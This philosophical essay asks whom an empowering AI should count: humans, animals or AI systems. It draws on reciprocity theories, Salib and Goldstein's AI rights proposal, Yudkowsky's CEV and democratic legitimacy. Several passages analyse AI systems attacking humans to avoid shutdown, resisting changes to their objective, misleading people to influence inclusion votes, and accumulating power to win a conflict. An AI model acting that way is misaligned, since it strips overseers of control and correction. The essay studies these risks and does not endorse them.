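Humans surely have more goals than other animals, even if nobody can list either's goals exactly. A hen wants food, a perch, somewhere to lay and a few other things, while a person may want to learn Welsh or open a bakery, and can think up a goal that nobody has had before. But it doesn't follow that an AI should empower only humans. If humans have more goals, an AI may be able to do more for them, which could be a reason to give them more help, but that doesn't make the hen's few goals worthless.

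It isn't clear that humans would get more help. Suppose a person has 1,024 options and a hen has 4. If the AI counts options directly, doubling them adds 1,024 for the person and only 4 for the hen. An AI that could help only one of them would therefore help the person, but it would still have a reason to help the hen whenever it could help both.

If the AI counts options in bits, doubling the options of either the hen or the person is worth 1 bit. A single extra option is worth about 0.32 bits to the hen and 0.0014 bits to the person, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power favours the weak and would widen the gap. So a being with more goals can get more help or less, depending on how the AI counts, but none of these methods values the hen's options at zero.

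The argument would also justify leaving out some humans. A rich and healthy person can achieve far more goals than a prisoner, but that is no reason to leave the prisoner out. And if an AI system could pursue many more goals than any human, the same reasoning would leave out all humans.

A defender might reply that human goals count because of their quality, since composing a symphony is better than taking a dust bath. Williams would say that this is true from the human point of view, and that the universe has no point of view. But then the argument rests on what humans value rather than on how many goals they have, which makes it the argument from membership again.

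A better argument starts from Du and colleagues' finding that guessing a goal works better than maximising empowerment when the possible goals are few and known. A hen has few goals, and an experienced keeper knows most of them, so an AI might do more for her by supplying food, shade and dry earth than by widening her options.

This gives a designer a reason to leave hens out of an empowerment target and provide for them under a separate rule, but not to ignore them. The reason is weaker for apes, elephants and dogs, whose wants probably vary more between individuals. Even a keeper who knows what hens generally like may not know what a particular hen wants at the moment, and doesn't have to guess if the hen can open the door herself.

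## The argument from reciprocity

According to the argument from reciprocity, people owe one another help because each of them can accept limits in return for others doing the same. A hen can't make a promise or hold anyone else to one, so on this view an AI that acts for people has no duty to make her more powerful, though it might be kind to. Someone who makes this argument can still accept that a second door is good for her.

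Philosophers who derive duties from agreement disagree about why agreement matters. Some think it matters because everyone who joins does better, and others because rules that everyone could accept are fair. These views have very different implications for weak humans and strong machines.

### Agreements for mutual advantage

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody is safe without a government, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Everyone therefore gains if all agree to give up the freedom to attack. Hobbes thought nobody could make such an agreement with animals, because they don't understand speech and so can't accept a right or give one up.

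David Gauthier rebuilt this idea with the tools of game theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two farmers can each grow 10 sacks of grain alone, or a total of 26 if they work together. Each will insist on at least 10, and they bargain over the extra 6. A rational farmer also keeps the bargain afterwards, provided the other is likely to, because known cheats soon have nobody to work with. Under this theory, someone who adds nothing to the harvest has no claim on it. Gauthier accepted that this kind of morality excludes animals and people born with severe disabilities.

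Strength also matters. In 1751 David Hume imagined creatures that could reason but were too weak to resist humans or make humans fear their resentment. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but wouldn't owe them justice. If AI systems become far stronger than people, humans will be in the position of Hume's creatures.

### Rules that everyone could accept

The American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon tried to keep bargaining power from shaping the agreement. In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own strength, talents, wealth or aims. In Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people know who they are, but they all want rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A strong person can't reasonably reject a fair rule just because threats would get her a better deal.

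Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but kept it outside his theory of justice. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*, Peter Carruthers argues that animals have no moral standing under either Rawls's theory or Scanlon's. In Rawls's theory, the people who choose the rules are rational and self-interested, so they will protect rational agents. Under Scanlon's, Carruthers argues, animal lovers cannot reject a rule just because they care deeply about the animals it ignores. Other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, make love and worship, and no rules would be left if strong feelings were enough to reject one.

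He seems right about animal lovers' feelings, but someone could also reject a rule on the animal's behalf. Scanlon considered having trustees do this, but didn't commit himself to trustees for animals. A hen's trustee could reject a rule that let people cage her for a trivial gain. Carruthers has three objections to such trustees. They would have no reason to settle for less than equal rights, and microbes, mountains and old buildings could have trustees too if animals did. He also thinks nobody would appoint them without already believing that animals matter, so the agreement would no longer explain why animals matter.

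The objection about mountains is weak, because a mountain has no point of view for a trustee to take up. The worry about circularity is more serious. Tom Regan tried to avoid it by extending Rawls's veil so that the choosers don't know their species. Choosers who might turn out to be hens would want rules that protect hens. Mark Rowlands developed the idea in the 1990s, arguing that the veil is meant to hide unearned advantages, such as talent or inherited wealth, and that being human or rational is also unearned.

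Carruthers concedes that people behind the veil of ignorance could set aside the knowledge that they are rational, just as they set aside their sex or social position. He replies that humans built morality to live together, and that evolution gave them the desire to justify themselves to one another because that desire helped the species survive. If the veil also hid species, he says, we would lose this account of where morality comes from and why anyone cares about it.

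Martha Nussbaum's objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) applies to that reply too. She argued that social contract theories conflate who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, raises the same issue about Carruthers, who wrote that moral principles are "by rational agents, for rational agents". People in Mesopotamia developed writing largely to keep accounts, but their descendants also used it for poems. Similarly, even if Carruthers is right about why humans developed morality, it doesn't follow that morality covers only humans.

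With an AI, it's easy to separate the question of who can agree to a rule from the question of whom the rule should protect, because engineers can write a rule that protects hens without any hen agreeing to it. Whether they should write it depends on the hens themselves, and knowing who can negotiate doesn't settle it.

One of Carruthers's own examples is also a problem for a strict reading of reciprocity. Astrid, an astronaut, has left Earth for good with a cat and the *Mona Lisa*, which she owns. Nobody else will ever see either of them again. She gets bored and looks for something to throw darts at. Carruthers grants that she does nothing wrong if she uses the painting, but thinks it would surely be wrong to use the cat. He later explains that the cruelty is wrong because of what it shows about Astrid's character. But if an AI with little or no character threw the darts, the cat would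 suffer just as much, and it's hard to believe that nothing would be wrong.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes milder theories, on which animals count for their own sake but have a lower status because they can't respect anyone's rights in return. Such a theory might justify giving a hen's power less weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring it.

### Humans who can't keep agreements

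A newborn baby can't keep an agreement, and neither can Marta, the woman with the household robot, if she develops severe dementia. Rawls's choosers can still protect them, because the choosers speak for whole family lines and every human descends from rational agents. Carruthers doubts that this works under Scanlon's theory, where people know their own circumstances and many know they will never have children. He also rejects the argument that people would want protection in case they become senile, because some say they would rather die quickly and he thinks the senile person may no longer be the same person.

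His own solution has two parts. The first is a slippery slope argument. There is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between someone who is forgetful and someone who is senile. Most people aren't careful theorists, so if rights depended on how rational someone was, unscrupulous people would soon find reasons to take rights from others. The line between humans and animals is sharp, so denying rights to animals doesn't carry the same danger.

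The other part of the argument is about social stability. Suppose your Mercedes is blocking the way out of a mine, and someone trapped inside must either wreck it or wait five days. You would accept that he had to wreck the car. But no parent could accept the destruction of their child to spare him the same wait, so people could not live with a rule that treated children only as things their parents value.

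Both arguments depend on human weaknesses that an AI may not have. If a rule graded rights by rationality, an AI could apply it exactly as written for centuries without sliding towards abuse. The danger would then come from the people who write and revise the rule, which is a real but narrower danger. The argument from stability protects Marta because her family and others would resist if the AI abandoned her. It would also protect dogs if people came to care about them as much as they care about children.

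Carruthers considers the objection that some societies practised infanticide openly and were still stable and otherwise humane. He answers that those societies relied on custom and religion, and that a modern society has to defend its rules in open discussion. Even if that is true, a baby's protection then depends on what kind of society it is born into.

### A circle of everyone alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a version of the argument to AI. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, requires choosing whose wishes a superintelligence should consult. On the Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he defends a list of everyone now alive. He calls this list a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out, even if each would privately prefer something else.

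Alice and Bob might each want the AI to follow only their own wishes. Carol, Dennis and Evelyn would have no reason to prefer either proposal unless it happened to suit them. All five could support following the wishes of everyone alive, and they can agree on this before anyone knows what the AI will conclude.

Animals don't sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry if someone tries to take over the world. Yudkowsky has two other replies about animals, which concern whether people could correct a mistake later and what animals themselves might turn out to want. As for the dead, he observes that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Aliens elsewhere can't withdraw their support either.

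Nor can infants, or peoples who have never had contact with the outside world, and he includes both. He gives four reasons:

- Ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead ones.
- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

Of these reasons, only the one about relatives has much to do with who can support or oppose a project, and it would also cover many pets. Animals will be present in the future too. If it's wrong to ignore living people because they are powerless, someone needs to explain why the same doesn't apply to living animals. The remaining reason, that "every living human" is a simple boundary, is true.

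Other rules may be natural too. In a comment below the article, a critic, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, imagines five people who each favor a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly work out. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would count every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doesn't think any of these rules stands out enough to settle the argument.

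He also questions whether equal weight would prevent conflict. The obvious way to stop people from fighting over the AI is to give each of them enough influence that fighting isn't worth it. Equal weight would give a head of state or the AI's main investor about one eight-billionth of the influence, the same as anyone else, and that may be far less than they think they could win.

Someone could reply that a superintelligence would create enough wealth to satisfy everybody. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes conflict however rich everyone becomes.

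Yudkowsky's circle still has a practical advantage, because many people already accept, at least in principle, that all humans count equally, while few accept Carol's rule. But his argument is about who gets a say, not about whose power the AI should promote. Carol and Dennis could agree both to consult only living humans and that the AI should let hens out of their cages.

### Who can keep a bargain

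Reciprocity doesn't always require a promise. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests. The people open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. In northern Mozambique, honey-hunters use a special call to attract the birds. Neither side has agreed to anything, but both do better if the exchange continues.

If that is enough for reciprocity, some animals qualify. If a being has to understand an agreement and stick to it, newborn babies don't qualify, but an AI system or an alien that could read a contract and reliably keep it would.

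The table shows how three kinds of agreement would treat some of these beings. The middle column follows Carruthers, and the last adds trustees for beings that can't argue for themselves.

| Candidate | Mutual advantage | Rules among rational agents | The same, with trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most living adults | Included while others gain from dealing with them | Included | Included |
| Newborn babies | Left out, unless a stronger party insists | Included, because a rule without them would be open to abuse and unstable | Included |
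| Hens | Left out | Left out | Included |
| AI systems that reason, keep agreements and are about as strong as humans | Included | Included | Included |
| Rational aliens far stronger than humans | Have no reason to deal with humans | Included | Included |

Carruthers's version comes closest to a humans-only list. It covers all humans and no one else as long as there are no other rational agents. Carruthers acknowledges this condition when he discusses other species. Like the argument from distinctiveness, his version therefore gives no basis for permanently excluding machines.

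Future people are also a problem for mutual advantage. Nobody alive today can benefit from or be harmed by someone born in 2200, yet most people who want an AI to protect human power want it to protect future people's power too.

Another objection is that it's dangerous to give more power to a being that can't promise to use it well. How dangerous it is depends on what the being could do with the power. Giving a hen a second door endangers no one, and people protect themselves from lions with fences and distance, without needing promises. The worry is much more serious for AI systems, which might be able to make promises and then break them.

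### Property rights for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out in detail how humans could have a reciprocal relationship with AI systems. They consider systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and are strong enough to do serious damage but not strong enough to win a conflict without risk. The law treats these systems as property. Their owners will want to switch off or retrain any system whose goals don't suit them, and the system will have reason to prevent that.

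Each side can attack the other, meaning that it tries to disempower it for good, or hold back. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they could have had if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Punishing the AI for attacking won't help, because it already expects its owners to switch it off and so has nothing more to lose.

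An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be switched off or deleted, but Salib and Goldstein show that this is fragile. Suppose that, with this right, a system that obeys its owners gets 1,500 and they get 3,500 from its work. The system then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000, and its owners do better by using it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the system and its owners have only 3,999 to share, which is too little to give the system at least 1,000 and its owners at least 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep respecting a right that costs them money.

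Their own proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might offer a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so trade creates value, while a right against deletion mostly transfers value from humans to the AI. Over many trades, the gains from peace could far exceed what either side could seize in an attack. Courts can enforce these small contracts, but they couldn't enforce one big promise not to destroy the other side, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

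Trade doesn't guarantee peace even in Salib and Goldstein's model. If each side expects the other to trade, both do best by trading, but if either expects an attack, it does best by attacking first. They therefore think the law would also help by showing each side what the other intends.

They say their argument depends only on how AI systems behave, not on whether the systems are conscious or can suffer. They would not give AI systems rights that might make humans less safe, including rights to privacy, self-improvement and self-replication. They take no firm position on political rights.

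The proposal has several weak points, most of which Salib and Goldstein discuss. One is that trade requires humans to have something to offer. An AI that is better than people at everything may still gain by paying them for some tasks. Suppose an hour of its time is worth 1,000 if it does research and 50 if it maintains servers. It does better to pay a person to maintain the servers, even if the person takes all day to do what the AI could do in an hour. But if the energy or land needed to keep that person alive is worth more to the AI than the work, trade no longer protects the person. And if the AI is strong enough to attack at almost no cost, giving it rights won't restrain it.

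Rights might also help an AI become strong enough to defeat humans. It could earn money, buy hardware and weapons, and attack once it was sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein answer that, in their model, such an AI would have attacked even without rights, so rights at least delay the conflict. They accept that a later war against a stronger AI could be worse. They would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose how they use computing power, and set heavy penalties. They also suggest that humans build defences, such as a system that could cripple advanced AI chip production in an emergency.

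The strength of this argument depends on how likely conflict would be if AI systems had no rights. In the model, conflict is practically certain when AI systems are moderately strong. But if companies could build systems whose goals fitted human goals well enough, there would be no war to prevent, and giving those systems property would just add to their power. The model also treats humans as one player and AI systems as another. In practice, a single company that cheats its AI trading partners, or a single system that attacks, could start a conflict that everyone else wanted to avoid.

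The proposal doesn't require putting AI systems in the beneficiary set. An AI with a humans-only target could treat other AI systems as trading partners and support contract rights for them if it expected those rights to keep humans safe.

### When resistance is the reason

Yudkowsky's circle and Salib and Goldstein's contracts both support a claim about stability, which is that a project's designers have a practical reason to offer acceptable terms to any group that can block the project or fight back. This reason applies to governments, to large parts of the public and perhaps one day to AI systems, but hardly at all to hens. The terms could be money, a veto or a guaranteed minimum of power, and needn't include a place in the beneficiary set.

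This reason has no bearing on who matters, since enslaved people mattered just as much when they had no chance of a successful revolt.

It can also reward threats. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this in one method of bargaining over an AI's goals, in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people really want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If any other dictator would bring about a good future for all, people outside the 1% face a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average of −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

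Humans themselves may lose the power to resist. If an AI protects people only because they can trade with it or fight it, its reason to protect them disappears once they can do neither. An empowerment target is supposed to work in that situation, so a designer who wants it to protect humans has to give the AI a reason that doesn't depend on what humans can do in return.

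## The argument that humans can include others later

Someone who wants an AI to empower only humans can agree that animals matter and leave their protection to humans. Humans who keep their power can protect animals whenever they decide to, so a designer doesn't have to settle now whom an AI should count. Yudkowsky has made the most detailed case for this, as part of his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

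### What people would want if they knew more

If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade, because your friend would probably ask for it if they knew what was there. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would model the mind of every living human and work out what each would want if they knew what the AI knows, had considered all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would then act where these improved wishes agree and leave people alone where they don't. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who have it. Yudkowsky (2004) suggests in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. He considers CEV too difficult for a first advanced AI.

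This process counts humans' wishes about animals, but not animals' own wishes. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that people might one day see as crimes, and he would let humanity's improved wishes decide whether to make chimpanzees citizens. On Arbital he adds that vegans wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent it.

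That is plausible for factory farms, because a superintelligence could presumably make meat without animals. It is less plausible for wild animals. Brian Tomasik argued in *CEV: a utilitarian critique* that some people want to keep nature free from human interference, or to spread life through the universe regardless of the suffering involved. He expects some of these wishes to survive reflection, just as people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree. He later became more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise between people with different values, but still worried about its possible conclusions.

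It's also unclear what the AI should do about animals when people's improved wishes conflict. Yudkowsky gives pizza toppings as an example of a choice the AI should leave to people, but some toppings are made from pigs. He also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But a vegan would see a ban on pig farming as preventing harm, while a farmer would see it as the AI imposing a way of life.

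### Why not count animals from the start

One of Yudkowsky's arguments on Arbital for leaving mammals out concerns the risk of error:

1. If humans ought to care about mammals, well-informed humans will decide to, and the AI will act on that decision.
2. If caring about mammals is a mistake, counting their wishes from the start could make the mistake permanent.
3. So it's better to count only humans and let them decide.

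The opening premise is close to true by definition for Yudkowsky, because he equates what is right, for any person, with what that person would want after this kind of improvement. Someone who thinks a hen's pain matters regardless of what humans would want has no reason to accept the premise.

Even on his view, your improved wishes might favour protecting animals while most other people's don't. He discusses a case in which 90% of people are "selfish bastards" who, even after reflection, would let anyone create artificial people and hurt them. In 2004 Yudkowsky called a similar outcome "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

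The other premise doesn't account for the fact that leaving mammals out is also a decision made at the start. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) points out that designers can't leave the AI to work out whose wishes count, since it needs an answer before it can consult anyone. He also thinks uncertainty about whether animals can suffer is a reason to include them, because if there is a real chance that a being can suffer, ignoring it risks wronging it.

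Yudkowsky also argues that animals' improved wishes might be very strange. He imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing a world where they become god-emperors ruling over other animals that suffer. This is a reason not to give animals a say, but a robot can still fit a door flap for Marta's dog without knowing what the dog would want if it were far more intelligent.

### An argument that leaves out most humans too

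Yudkowsky admits that these two arguments would equally justify counting only the people who contributed to the AI project. By the same reasoning, if the contributors ought to care about everybody else, their improved wishes will include that care. If counting everybody would be a mistake, it could be a permanent one, and the wishes of the other eight billion people might contain "some spectacular horror".

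He takes the possibility of such a horror seriously and suggests a check. The AI first works out what everyone's improved wishes agree on. The contributors' improved wishes then determine whether the AI accepts or rejects the result as a whole, but they can't change it. If the AI rejects the result, it repeats the process, this time ignoring the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If it has to reject that result too, it shuts down safely.

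Yudkowsky then asks why the AI shouldn't include animals from the start and apply the same check. He answers with the argument that the circle should be one people can agree on, since animals neither support the project nor object to it. So neither the risk of error nor the strangeness of animal wishes explains why the line should fall around humans, because if humans could reject the result, they could also rule out the god-emperors.

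### Extrapolating every sentient being

Moret proposes that a superintelligence do what all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel, would agree on wanting. He starts with two fictional versions of CEV, one that consults only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI and one that consults only men. The chief executive might come to care about everyone equally after enough reflection, but few people would take that risk if they could consult all humans instead. Moret thinks that consulting only humans would expose animals to the same risk.

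He then asks us to imagine a world where men had treated everyone else as humans treat farmed animals, keeping them in unbearable conditions and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. We would have even less trust in what those men would want on reflection. The way humans treat farmed animals should therefore lower our confidence in what humanity would want on reflection.

The argument that humans can include others later also has some historical support. In 1893 New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote, so people who hold all the power do sometimes share it. But it did so after campaigners had collected almost 32,000 signatures, and animals such as hens can't petition for themselves.

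Moret's main concern is suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. If humans with a superintelligence don't come to care about other beings, they could cause it in several ways:

- They might settle other planets and take wild animals along, for the sake of spreading life or because they like nature.
- Spacecraft might carry microbes that evolve, over a very long time, into animals that suffer.
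- Researchers might run detailed simulations of history or evolution, with minds in them that feel pain.
- The AI might build programs to control its own internal processes, and some of these might be able to suffer.

He gives three reasons why being left out by an AI would put non-humans at more risk than humans. Digital minds may take few resources to copy. Wild animals keep breeding without anyone's help, whereas suffering humans could resist or escape unless a captor kept working to stop them. And it's often hard to tell whether an animal or a program is suffering, while a person can usually say so.

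Moret doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. He argues that the harm would be so great that even a small chance matters. But he acknowledges that including more beings also carries small chances of enormous harm. An AI designed to value digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to notice that they suffer. A programming error might reverse its objective, so that it brought about the opposite of what all sentient beings want. Including fewer beings could make some accidents of this kind less bad. Trying to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off. He therefore concludes that there are very strong reasons for his proposal if it would work as intended, but that it isn't clear whether anyone should try it in practice.

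Moret also has to say how beings that don't exist yet would join. Suppose there are 100 beings, and the AI tries to satisfy whoever will exist after it acts. It could create 10,000 minds that only want a light to stay on, leave the light on, and satisfy 99% of everyone. Under Moret's rule, the AI always acts on the wishes of beings that already exist, and newcomers count only once they exist. He says the existing beings would know this and so wouldn't ask for large numbers of trivial minds. But any group that controls a majority could still keep it by creating more minds like its own.

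Moret considers three objections:

- *Predators might have violent wishes.* He replies that their victims' wish not to suffer would be far stronger.
- *Most people would vote against the proposal.* He replies that an AI would affect animals too, which gives them a claim to be represented.
- *Humans would be replaced by improved versions of themselves.* He replies that the AI would make these changes to models of people's minds and leave the people as they are.

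The reply about predators is the weakest, at least for anyone worried about human power. It explains why the AI would prevent agony, but humans could lose control of their future without any agony. Humans would object, but other beings would greatly outnumber them. The trade news site Green Queen reports an estimate that 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any one time. That is nearly three for every human, not counting fish or wild animals.

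### More power with the same values

Indirect inclusion depends on humans coming to want what is right. In theory, an AI following CEV brings this about by working out what people would want if they were better informed. An empowerment target has no such step, since Heitzig and Potham's robot works without knowing what people want. The robot would make it easier for one person to rescue hens from a farm and for another to build a bigger farm.

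The opening premise of Yudkowsky's argument from error therefore doesn't carry over. If humans ought to care about hens, a humans-only empowerment target makes them better able to act on that, but they have to reach the conclusion themselves. More power might help them reach it. People with more education and free time can think harder about what they eat, and cheap meat substitutes would make it easier for them to change their minds. But the target doesn't require any of this.

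It also removes the protection CEV gives to strong minority views. An AI that doesn't know what people want can't tell that 10% of a town care intensely about hens while the rest barely care. If the town bans cages, the AI counts the option each farmer loses but not the hens' gain. It would have equal reason to preserve the town's ability to pass such a law and its ability to repeal one.

Yudkowsky's worry about strange wishes mostly disappears for animals, because having more options doesn't give a hen strange wishes. But what a capable AI system would do with more power may be just as hard to predict.

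Farming gives some idea of what has happened to animals as humans have gained power without improving their values. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or nearly 11 for each person alive. The total rose by about 1.85% from 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%.

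These figures don't include fish, which the United Nations counts by weight. Sentient Media, a news site about farming and animals, gives a low estimate of 211 million farmed fish killed each day. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects increases between 2023 and 2033 of 11 billion chickens raised for meat each year, 19 billion fish, 230 billion shrimps and 4 trillion insects. The insect figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 13.3 trillion, and it matters only if insects can feel or have goals.

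A hen's power depends more on how she lives than on her slaughter, so the most relevant figure here is the estimate, also reported by Green Queen, that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Many of them can do almost nothing except eat, drink and stand or lie down.

Human power has grown enormously since 1960, and Faunalytics finds that the number of chickens and ducks slaughtered per person has risen steadily over the same period. Population growth alone can't explain the increase in slaughter. But this doesn't prove that more human power is bad for animals in general. The people who buy cheap meat also pass laws against cruelty, as a commenter on Tomasik's essay pointed out, and many of them never see how the animals live. Someone who favours CEV can reply that all this happened under unimproved values, but that reply doesn't help a humans-only empowerment target, because the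 AI would be increasing the power of people with those same values.

### What humans could undo

The case for waiting also assumes that beings are easier to add to the beneficiary set later than to remove. Whether that is true depends on the being. The table assumes that humans keep enough power to change course.

| Mistake | What humans could still put right | What they couldn't put right |
|---|---|---|
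| Leaving out animals | Cages, laws, damaged habitats | Lives already spent in cages, extinct species |
| Including animals | Land use, spending, rules for farms | Opportunities that people missed in the meantime |
| Leaving out AI systems that can feel | Working conditions, limits on their freedom | Suffering that has already happened |
| Including AI systems that shouldn't count | Permissions and resources, while humans are still stronger | Power that the systems can defend |

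Wrongly excluding animals does more permanent damage than wrongly including them. Freeing all caged hens in 2060 would do nothing for the hens who died before then. But if people decide they gave hens too much land, they can take it back, and the hens can't stop them. People can do this only while they still have the power to act, and protecting that power is one purpose of a human floor.

Unlike hens, AI systems might resist correction. Leaving out a system that can suffer may allow something terrible, but a designer who wrongly empowers a hostile system may never get another chance to correct the mistake. The case for waiting to empower AI systems is therefore much stronger than it is for hens, though it is no reason to delay protecting AI systems from distress.

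Whichever beings the AI counts at first, it may resist a later change. Yudkowsky recognised early on that an AI that maximises a fixed objective won't let anyone tamper with that objective. In the earlier example, ten humans have 10 bits each and 100 hens have 2 bits each. Suppose the AI counts only the humans, and people propose adding the hens with a human floor of 5 bits. Aggregate human power would drop from 6.7 to 1.7 if the humans then fell to the floor, so the AI would have a reason to prevent the change. If the AI instead counts both groups and people propose removing the hens, it would have a reason to prevent that too, because the combined figure would drop from −4.6 to −6.6 if the hens then lost all their power.

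An AI that empowers only humans also has some reason to preserve their ability to rewrite its objective, because that ability is a form of human power. Whether this outweighs its reason to resist the change depends on the details, so a designer who relies on humans adding others later can't just assume that the AI will let them.

### Adding others in stages

Yudkowsky thinks an AI's starting rules should avoid steps that humans can't take back. He would base the AI on humanity's collective wishes rather than each person's separate wishes, because a collective could vote to give individuals control, but individuals would have no way to return to a collective decision. He wouldn't even include a bill of rights at the start, because if he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong.

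The simplest staged design has the AI empower only humans at first and lets them add other beings by an agreed procedure. This keeps the decision with people, but they would often benefit from keeping others out. The longer they rely on cheap meat or unpaid digital labour, the more they lose by changing. If the procedure requires near-unanimity, a small group that profits from the current arrangement can block any addition. A low threshold makes it easier to include animals, but it also makes it easier for persuasive AI systems to get themselves included.

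A better version would add temporary protections while people decide. The AI could refuse to help drive species to extinction, take wild animals to other planets, or create large numbers of minds that might suffer. Each rule would prevent something that humans couldn't reverse later, and most people would give up very little. These rules wouldn't help hens now in cages, so a designer would also need a rule about existing farms. That rule would require people to give up more and would be harder to agree on.

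A designer could also reverse the default for animals by counting them from the start, subject to a guaranteed minimum for humans, and giving humans the right to exclude them after a trial period. People would decide after seeing what they give up by including animals. Yudkowsky suggests a similar final check on CEV, in which a person he calls the Last Judge looks at the predicted outcome and can only say yes or no. This limit makes it harder for the judge to reshape the future to suit themselves. A trial would make less sense for AI systems, because by its end they might be too strong to exclude.

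Moret's rule, under which new beings count as soon as they exist, is riskiest when those beings are digital minds. A company that could copy its software a billion times could add a billion members to the beneficiary set without asking anyone. Requiring a human decision before each new kind of mind joins would prevent this, but some minds that deserve to count would then have to wait.

All of these designs require the AI to stay out of the decision. If its target counts only humans, it has a reason to discourage people from including other beings. It could mislead them about what hens or digital minds are like, without blocking a vote. Heitzig and Potham think an AI pursuing their own objective might manipulate people's beliefs as a side effect. A staged design would therefore need a separate rule against influencing the choice, and people would need information about animals and AI systems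 from sources the AI doesn't control.

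## The argument from democratic legitimacy

All the staged designs leave it to people to decide whether other beings join the beneficiary set later. But somebody also has to approve the list the AI starts with. An AI that allocates housing, runs power grids and advises ministers would affect many people who never chose its aims. If a developer adds hens to those aims, everyone bears the cost of the developer's opinion about hens. The argument runs like this:

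1. An AI with wide power over people needs authorisation from those it governs.
2. Only humans can authorise anything.
3. Most humans haven't authorised a wide target.
4. So developers may not give such an AI a wide target.

This argument doesn't depend on whether hens matter. Someone who thinks they matter a great deal can still accept it, just as someone can support a new tax but object to a minister who collects it without a vote in parliament.

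### When an AI needs permission

The demand for authorisation draws on a common intuition about democracy. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes it as the thought that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, since without one they are likely to live under forces they can't control. Marta's household robot hardly raises the issue, because it needs her consent and has to obey the law but doesn't need the town's approval for her dog flap. The premise applies to systems whose decisions people can't easily avoid, though it's unclear exactly how hard to avoid those decisions must be.

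The law professor Gilad Abiri thinks the problem already exists. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he criticises the AI company Anthropic for writing a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude on its own authority. Abiri grants that the document is serious and that Anthropic published it openly. But he argues that transparency doesn't amount to legitimacy, because publishing a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects.

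Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, put less weight on authorisation. They point out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules, so a legitimate process can still produce bad rules. They would train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even where most people would prefer otherwise. They also doubt that the usual training method, which rewards answers that human raters like, is democratic, because it reflects the preferences of whichever raters the developer paid.

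Legitimacy and quality are different things, but this doesn't refute the argument's premise. A good target can lack authority, and imposing it may still wrong the people who have to live with it. At most, a developer could argue, as people who seize power for a good cause usually do, that this wrong is smaller than the harm it prevents.

### Everyone affected, or everyone subject to the rules

One could defend the premise that only humans can authorise by saying that humanity is the group that governs itself. In *Democratically Binding*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2011) rejects this kind of answer. If democracy took existing groups as given, he argues, nobody could have called for votes for workers or women in the name of democracy, and a community where one person in a thousand can vote would be no less democratic than one where every adult can.

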